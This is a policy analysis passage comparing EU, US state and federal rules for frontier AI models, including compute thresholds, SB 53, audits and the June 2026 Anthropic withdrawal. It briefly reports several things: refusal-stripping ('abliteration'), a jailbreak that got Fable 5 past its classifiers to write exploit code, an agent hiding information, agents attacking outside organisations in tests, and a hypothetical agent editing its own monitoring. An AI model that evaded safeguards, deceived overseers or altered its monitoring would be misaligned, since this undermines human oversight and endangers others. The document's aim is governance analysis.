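Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties only if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the upper tier and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission reasons that a modification this large will noticeably change what the model can do, and admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

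Modifications that use far less compute than the Commission's thresholds can change a model's behaviour. *Thomson* lists the compute its developer used to change the values of one of its models. The whole job took 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 49 hours on a single modern chip. One stage tested "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse requests. That stage took 15 minutes on eight chips. The Commission's lowest threshold, a third of 10^23 FLOP, is nearly 280 times the compute used for the whole job.

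So a group could download a powerful model, strip out its refusals in an afternoon and publish the result without becoming a provider under these rules. The original provider still has to consider this possibility when it assesses the risks of releasing the model. The Commission holds the modifier responsible for very large modifications because it accepts that the original provider cannot foresee their effects. But removing refusals takes little computing power and is common, so a provider can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

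### Computation at the time of use

A model's abilities also depend on how much computing it does when someone uses it. The small model with 30 billion parameters does about 6 × 10^10 FLOP for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer takes 3 × 10^13 FLOP. A user with a hard problem could instead have it make 1,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each and pick the best. That takes 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, 40,000 times as much, and may solve a problem that the model nearly always gets wrong on the first try. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP counts only the computing used to make the model.

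*Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one go, but may take only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer. The paper finds that the EU's threshold, Biden's revoked order and the UK's voluntary approach attach no duties to computation at the time of use. Software that gives a modest model tools and a memory can also turn it into a capable agent without more training. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

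A computing threshold for the use of models would be hard to write. Training happens once, at one company, while millions of customers use the model, often through a company that didn't train it. A research hospital might use 10^20 FLOP to answer a single question about a protein, while somebody building a weapon might use a hundredth of that. To tell them apart, a regulator or cloud provider would have to look at what people ask, and *Beyond Training* warns that monitoring individual queries affects privacy far more than monitoring training runs.

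The existing duties can cover part of the gap for models above the threshold. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so a provider that gives its model one quick attempt per test question, when customers can pay for a thousand, is arguably not complying. Annex XIII also lets the Commission consider a model's autonomy and tools. But if a small model becomes dangerous only with heavy use, nobody has to run those tests unless the Commission designates it first.

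### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of thresholds accept much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended using compute only as a first filter, followed by capability tests. Similarly, a doctor who orders a scan for everyone with a certain blood result will scan some healthy people, which is acceptable if the scan is cheap and the disease is serious. *Beyond Training*, which is critical of thresholds, also calls them useful as a pre-screen but not sufficient.

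The reply answers the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, since the closer look will clear them, but not the complaint about dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody looks at those. In principle, the Act does not depend on compute alone. Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can add benchmarks that show them. Until it does, under its guidelines, a provider has to notify only when its model passes 10^25 FLOP or when it heavily modifies a model that is already in the upper tier. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note put the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list.

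The order should probably be reversed. The Commission could require every provider above 10^24 FLOP to run a short set of standard tests, for instance on biology and hacking, and report the scores. The tests would then cover both the small model trained on a larger one's answers and the mixture-of-experts model. They would need to be secret or change often so that developers could not train for them, and the AI Office would need staff to read the results. Testing would still cost each provider little compared with training.

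### A harm nobody has thought of

The EU's compute threshold is not tied to specific harms, so it does not have to be amended for each new one, whereas adding tools for faking nude images to the EU's list of banned uses took eleven months. The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must look for serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and must keep looking after release.

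The law covers effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable". A harm that nobody has thought of is not foreseeable, so the provider need not find it before release. Once it happens, it is actual, and the provider's existing duties cover it. For example, doctors in several countries might notice patients with bipolar disorder giving up lithium after a chatbot praised the idea. If the chatbot runs on a model in the upper tier, its provider has to assess the problem as soon as it could affect public health on a large scale, and reduce it, perhaps by retraining the model to disagree more. The AI Office can demand the provider's records and order a fix. None of this requires proving that the company meant to manipulate anyone, which was the difficulty with the bans in Texas.

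The tests for loss of control could reveal that an agent tends to hide information, as the office agent did, before thousands of firms install the same product. The threshold puts no duty on those firms.

This is the EU's strongest rule for preventing a catastrophe, because it requires a company to test whether its model can help with biological weapons before anyone can misuse it. But it gives no legal claim to the woman who stopped taking lithium.

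She is also worse off if the chatbot runs on a small model. A companion app with 100,000 users can work well on a model with 30 billion parameters. If that model was trained with 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, its provider has no duty to look for systemic risks, whereas China's companion rules would require a safety assessment of the app. The EU could impose the duty only by designating the model, and the Commission would first have to hear about the patients.

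## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models, and all three set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. The EU requires providers to look for several kinds of large-scale harm, including harm to fundamental rights, whereas the state laws cover only catastrophes, defined by the number of deaths or the dollar value of the damage.

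### A veto and a study of thresholds

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered AI models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. It would also have covered anyone who spent $10 million or more modifying such a model, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. They would also have needed a way to shut down the models they controlled, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because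 smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

Newsom then asked three experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment to lead a study of how the state should govern such models. The study led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which compares four kinds of threshold.

| Threshold based on | Example | When a company can know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
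| The company | Number of employees | At any time | Misses small companies with powerful models |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training | Ignores how people get and use the model |
| The model | Score on a hacking test | After development | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | The developer may not have the figures |

The report advises legislators to start from the purpose of the rule. If they want to spare start-ups, a company's size is a sensible measure, and if they want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, test results are better. The report also advises them to ask whether outsiders can check the measure. An earlier New York rule on AI let companies decide whether it applied to them, and outsiders saw little sign of compliance.

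The report recommends against using compute alone. It also cautions against ordinary measures of company size, such as headcount, which could miss a small developer like China's DeepSeek while covering large firms in other industries that are only trying out AI.

### Two triggers in SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law still uses model size, the measure he had objected to, and adds company revenue. Revenue is less of a problem than the report feared, because it only decides how many duties a company has once it has trained a large enough model, so a supermarket chain with billions in sales and a modest chatbot has no duties under the law.

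The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes later fine-tuning but not compute that somebody else used, so the law does not cover a start-up that adapts another company's model. Frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

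SB 53 places extra duties on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report to the state on risks from their internal use of models. The law's financial penalties apply only to this group, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot fine it under SB 53.

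The legislature partly conceded Newsom's earlier point, accepting in the act's opening findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need another law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider how easily a company can tell in advance whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

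### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier draft set the first figure at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

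- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The second and third items make this one of the few legal definitions that describe agentic failures directly. The definition excludes drops in a company's share price and information that people could easily find elsewhere. New York and Illinois copied it almost word for word.

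The duty to report incidents is narrow. A company must report a theft of its model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

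Suppose a company's AI agent breaks into a payment network and shuts it down for two days, costing shops $400 million but hurting nobody. The company probably would not have to report this, because the loss is below the $1 billion threshold and the agent deceived the network's owner, not the agent's developer. Regulators would most want to hear about near misses like this, since the next one could be larger. Aviation regulators collect confidential reports of safety problems, including ones that hurt nobody.

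One argument for SB 53's narrow list comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so that trivial reports would not bury important ones, and widening it with experience. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents. But only the legislature can widen the list, while New York lets its regulator consider further reporting requirements.

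### Frameworks, internal use and whistleblowers

A large developer's framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

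The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally. This goes further than China's service rules and, for models used only in research, probably further than the EU's duties. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company might report that it lets an agent change its own monitoring software and has judged the danger low. SB 53 gives the office no power to make the company restrict the agent.

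Employees may be the only people who know that such a summary is wrong. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

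SB 53's own whistleblower protections apply only to a "covered employee", meaning someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this narrow wording to late amendments. Suppose an engineer who runs the company's data centres sees colleagues skip a safety test. If the company's safety framework promises the test, skipping it violates SB 53, so California's general whistleblower law should protect her if she reports it. If the framework doesn't promise the test, she can report only that she thinks the model is dangerous. A member of the safety team would be protected for reporting that, but she probably wouldn't be.

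### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final text moved closer to California's definitions but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states' laws combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

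| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Same | Same |
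| Reports on internal use | Every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration and fees | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

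New York's main addition is a regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the law and write rules. Large developers will pay the office's costs. They must also register before developing or offering a frontier model in the state, but the penalty for failing to register is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

### The company's own threshold

These laws contain a second capability trigger, which each company writes for itself. A company that meets the compute threshold must have a framework setting out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a test finds them.

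For example, one threshold in Anthropic's framework, as it stood in May 2025, was whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Models that could needed stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

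Suppose another company adopts the same threshold and defines "significantly" as at least doubling what a beginner can achieve. To test its next model, it has 30 biology graduates spend two days planning how to produce a pathogen with the model's help, while 30 others use only a search engine. Experts find that the first group's plans cover 42% of the essential steps and the second group's 30%. That is 1.4 times as many, so the company releases the model with ordinary safeguards. But an attacker could work with the model for three months. In a trial of that length, the model's users would have covered 75% of the steps, 2.5 times the others' 30%.

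The attorney general's options depend mostly on what the company promised. If its framework required a three-month trial and the company ran a two-day one, it violated the framework and could owe up to $1 million. If the framework left the length open, the company has probably complied with the law. Its published claim that the model was below the threshold was false, but SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

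The attorney general also can't use SB 53 to delay the release, order a longer trial or take the model off the market. In the EU, the AI Office could evaluate the model itself and demand stronger safeguards or a recall. No California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). People the model helped injure could still sue under other laws, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place.

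Penalising companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. If a company commits only to "consider further measures", that promise is almost impossible to break. New York requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, which should make such wording riskier there. A company can also raise its threshold when a competitor releases a more dangerous model, and it must publish its reasons but doesn't need anyone's approval.

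Publication lets researchers compare companies' thresholds, and a company that quietly drops a test now risks a lawsuit, whereas before 2026 it risked only bad publicity. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that disclosure combined with outside verification can lead companies to compete on safety. SB 53 requires disclosure but makes verification optional, since a company only has to say how much it involved outside evaluators.

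### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside verification (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

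The audit covers compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. In the pathogen trial example, an auditor would discover that the company had promised three months of testing and done two days, but would not have to ask whether doubling a beginner's success is a sensible threshold. Such an audit is useful against carelessness and broken promises, but much less useful against a bad framework that the company follows faithfully.

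In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding approach, in which auditors would verify a company's claims and judge its practices against industry standards. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The highest would let auditors rule out serious deception, but it is not yet technically possible.

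Brundage and colleagues also identify two problems that the Illinois law leaves largely unsolved. The company chooses and pays its auditor, so it can replace a strict one with a lenient one the following year. They want standard terms that prevent this, and a body that oversees the auditors. The second problem is that audit findings can become outdated within days or weeks. If a company replaces its main model every two months, a yearly audit examines at most one of the six models it releases that year. Yearly audits are better suited to things that change more slowly, such as who can approve a release.

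Few firms can do this work yet, which is one reason for the delay until 2028. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits in California from 2030, but the final law does not. California has since passed two laws to build up the profession, according to Moses. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI to register from 2029, but neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

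### The first year under SB 53

Nobody outside California's state government can tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as are the summaries on internal use. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year, starting in 2027. The attorney general can collect a penalty only by filing a lawsuit, which would be public, and seems to have filed none by early December 2026.

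The absence of lawsuits could mean that companies are complying, or that nobody has found the violations. The state has no inspectors who visit developers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million minimum for liability. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its turnover.

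Because its definitions are narrow, SB 53 did not cover the first incidents in 2026 in which AI agents attacked outside organisations during testing, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called that a mistake. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the law's narrower scope partly to lobbying by technology companies.

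On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Moses lists the order's subjects as compulsory independent checks, auditors stationed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. Two months later, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Most of this would need new legislation. A California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, when the Illinois audits begin, unless two-thirds of the legislature voted for it to start sooner.

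*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices about SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois have already borrowed most of the law's text, including its weaknesses.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some policy researchers favor entity-based regulation, which would apply to a company as a whole once it does enough advanced AI work. The trigger might be the company's total yearly spending on AI research, and the duties would cover how it manages all its models, from security to the approval of new releases.

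One argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is that a company can cause a disaster through poor management even if each of its models passes every test. Brundage and colleagues make a similar case for auditing whole companies. They argue that risk comes from how software, computing hardware and management interact, and that a model can cause harm without being released. For example, an auditor who tests only the model would not notice if 400 employees could copy its weights to a laptop.

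A compute threshold also becomes harder to apply as companies combine models. If a company trains six specialised models with 8 × 10^25 FLOP each and connects them into one team of agents, it has used 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP in total. None of the models reaches 10^26, so the company has no duties under any of the three state laws, though a trigger based on spending would cover it.

A small company, however, can build a dangerous model cheaply, for instance by training it on a stronger model's answers, and a spending threshold would miss it. A company's research budget is also often secret and depends partly on accounting choices, whereas outsiders can at least estimate the compute used to train a very large model. And a rule that applies only to the developer does not cover other people who download its model, so the developer's good management no longer helps if a group removes the model's refusals.

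The state laws count affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting itself up, and they require safety frameworks to cover management and security as well as individual models. But revenue is a poor way to decide which developers these rules should cover. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and $40 million in sales could train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and use it only for its own research. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would need neither a safety framework nor reports on internal use, even though its model could cause a catastrophe only through internal use or theft.

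A sensible change would be to keep the compute threshold and replace the revenue test with a test of AI spending. This would cover the well-funded start-up and still exempt companies that train small models. The team of six models would remain outside the law unless legislators also counted the combined compute of models that work together.

### Everyday harms

All three laws deal only with the most severe harms, and none lets an injured person sue for a violation, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes. Critics of this focus can point to people AI is already harming. SB 53 does nothing for the woman who stopped taking lithium after a chatbot praised the idea, or for M. Garcia, whom a screening tool confused with other tenants.

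The definition doesn't capture harms that build up slowly. If 60 people killed themselves over a year after a chatbot encouraged them in separate conversations, the deaths would exceed the threshold of 50, but they would not come from a single incident, and a chatbot's encouragement is not one of the three listed kinds of conduct. SB 53 would therefore not require the company to look for the problem or report it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine this kind of harm too, including addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm.

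The usual reply is that other laws cover these cases, including California's law on companion chatbots and its privacy rules on automated decisions. SB 53 expressly adds its duties to those in other laws. There is also a practical case for a separate law on catastrophes, because one that included tenant screening and mental health would have applied to thousands of companies and probably met even more opposition than SB 1047 did.

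This reply is convincing where the other laws exist. It is weaker in a state that passes a frontier law first and leaves the rest for later, because legislators may feel they have already dealt with AI. The Illinois act also reserves all regulation of frontier models to the state, whereas California's law bars city rules only on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If Chicago required frontier models to refer users in crisis to a helpline, a developer could argue that the city had no power to do so.

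## The US order to withdraw two Anthropic models in June 2026

In one evening in June 2026, the US Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market. SB 53 does not let California do this. Customers could not use the models again until 1 July. The department used export control powers that Congress had not written for AI.

### A voluntary scheme ten days old

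In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and gave access only to selected partners who would use it to find and fix flaws in software. The announcement worried officials, and on 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework based on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models".

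Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

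On paper, this rule is more purely capability-based than the EU's or the states', because its trigger is a measured ability rather than training compute. But a developer can estimate its own compute, while it has to ask the government about a classified threshold. The scheme cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence (section 3(c)), and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court (section 5(c)).

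*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a mandatory system would nonetheless need the benchmark as its groundwork. The agencies had 50 days left to build the benchmark when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic.

### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners.

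Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The Decoder reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

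The two sides disagree about the next day. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Officials say they had spent hours trying to persuade the company. They had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow and not a serious threat.

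At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, 2026). American users could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

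### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The department has sent such letters fairly often to firms that sell chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

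Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether the law supports the order. Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, and on a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. The regulation is an odd basis for a ban that covers all foreign nationals, since most of them have no connection to those countries.

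It is also unclear whether Anthropic exported anything. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But Fable 5 users only receive answers to their questions and never see the model's weights or code. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

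The department's best reply is that a foreign company could train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished software, yet handing over the finished software does not count as this kind of export. Another theory is that a particular answer might contain controlled information, such as how to make a restricted product. That could justify blocking such answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole.

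Legion Legaltech, one of the parties challenging the order, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### The stated reason and the other reasons

Lutnick's letter gave one reason, an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia would obtain or use the models. It mentioned neither cybersecurity nor Amazon, according to Gizmodo, and did not explain what those services could do with the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received no specific details of the concern.

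Officials gave other reasons outside the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that they told Anthropic the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities. They also accused the company of failing to "honor" the executive order, which was voluntary, and of giving Mythos to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had withdrawn that access without being threatened.

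In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler described assessing models as the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department does not seem to have published any evaluation from before the order.

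Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. The order did not restrict any of the eight. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting the company, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

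The public record therefore does not show that a tested capability was the reason for the order. Capability was certainly part of the context, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. A capability-based rule like the EU's could well have covered both models, but it would have applied before 9 June and without a jailbreak.

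Restricting access by nationality does not fit a hacking threat either. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian engineer working on its safeguards lost access.

### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick found the safeguards against diversion appropriate and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

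Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and passes blocked requests to a weaker model. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards do not seem to justify a worldwide withdrawal.

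Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Another company with a jailbroken model therefore could not tell from this case whether it would need to improve its filter or its relations with Washington.

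Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four measures: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little work an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with eight other models is right. A jailbreak that let beginners break into many kinds of hospital system on the first try would score high on the first three, and few people would object to a shutdown.

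### GPT-5.6 and a request with no order behind it

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), it was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June, initially releasing the model to around 20 partners. It said publicly that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

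Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI then did more testing and that the administration cleared a broad launch on 7 July. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. The process was more orderly than the one Anthropic went through, because a government body tested the model first and no customer lost access to a product overnight. But the government did not name a score that GPT-5.6 had to achieve, and no known legal order required OpenAI to wait.

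| | Executive order's framework | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Score on a classified hacking benchmark | Decision about two named models | Decision about one named model |
| Timing | Before release | Three days after release | Before release |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Licence requirement, with penalties | None |
| Published criteria | None | None | None |
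| Reason given | Not applicable | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Security concerns |
| Way to resist | Stay out | Apply for a licence, negotiate or sue | Refuse, and risk an export order |

### Licensing in practice

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. He reasons that OpenAI agreed to a "request" two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Kessler came close to confirming this in July, when he told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's path. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied it, telling CNBC that the administration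 does not provide approvals for AI releases. That denial is hard to reconcile with the wait for GPT-5.6.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters because the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch.

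Secrecy also makes abuse hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. Anthropic had reason to worry about its own treatment. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk in February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it is hard to tell whether officials acted for safety or to crush a company they disliked. The second explanation is weaker because the government also restricted a competitor's model, GPT-5.6, though much less severely.

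The defence of the order is that officials needed to move quickly. They issued it within about a day of Jassy's call, far faster than legislators could have acted. They had few alternatives, since no US statute let them recall an AI model. They could not know on the Friday how serious the jailbreak was, and if it had let criminals shut down hospitals, a weekend's delay could have led to deaths. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP.

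This is a good argument for having an emergency power, and the critics mostly accept it. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to override. The argument is a much weaker defence of the secrecy and the missing criteria. Kessler testified that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off that other departments give on licence applications, so few people outside the Commerce Department had to agree. On 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick three things a company needs to know before it releases a model: what standard he had applied, whether other models met it and who would decide on restoring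 access.

Rules would not have made the response slower. Suppose a statute let officials suspend a model at once, but required written reasons within two days and ended the suspension after 14 days unless tests showed that the model gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic would still have had to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June, but it would have had written reasons to respond to by 14 June. By 26 June, four days before the department lifted the controls, CAISI would have had to compare Fable 5 with the eight other models or let it return.

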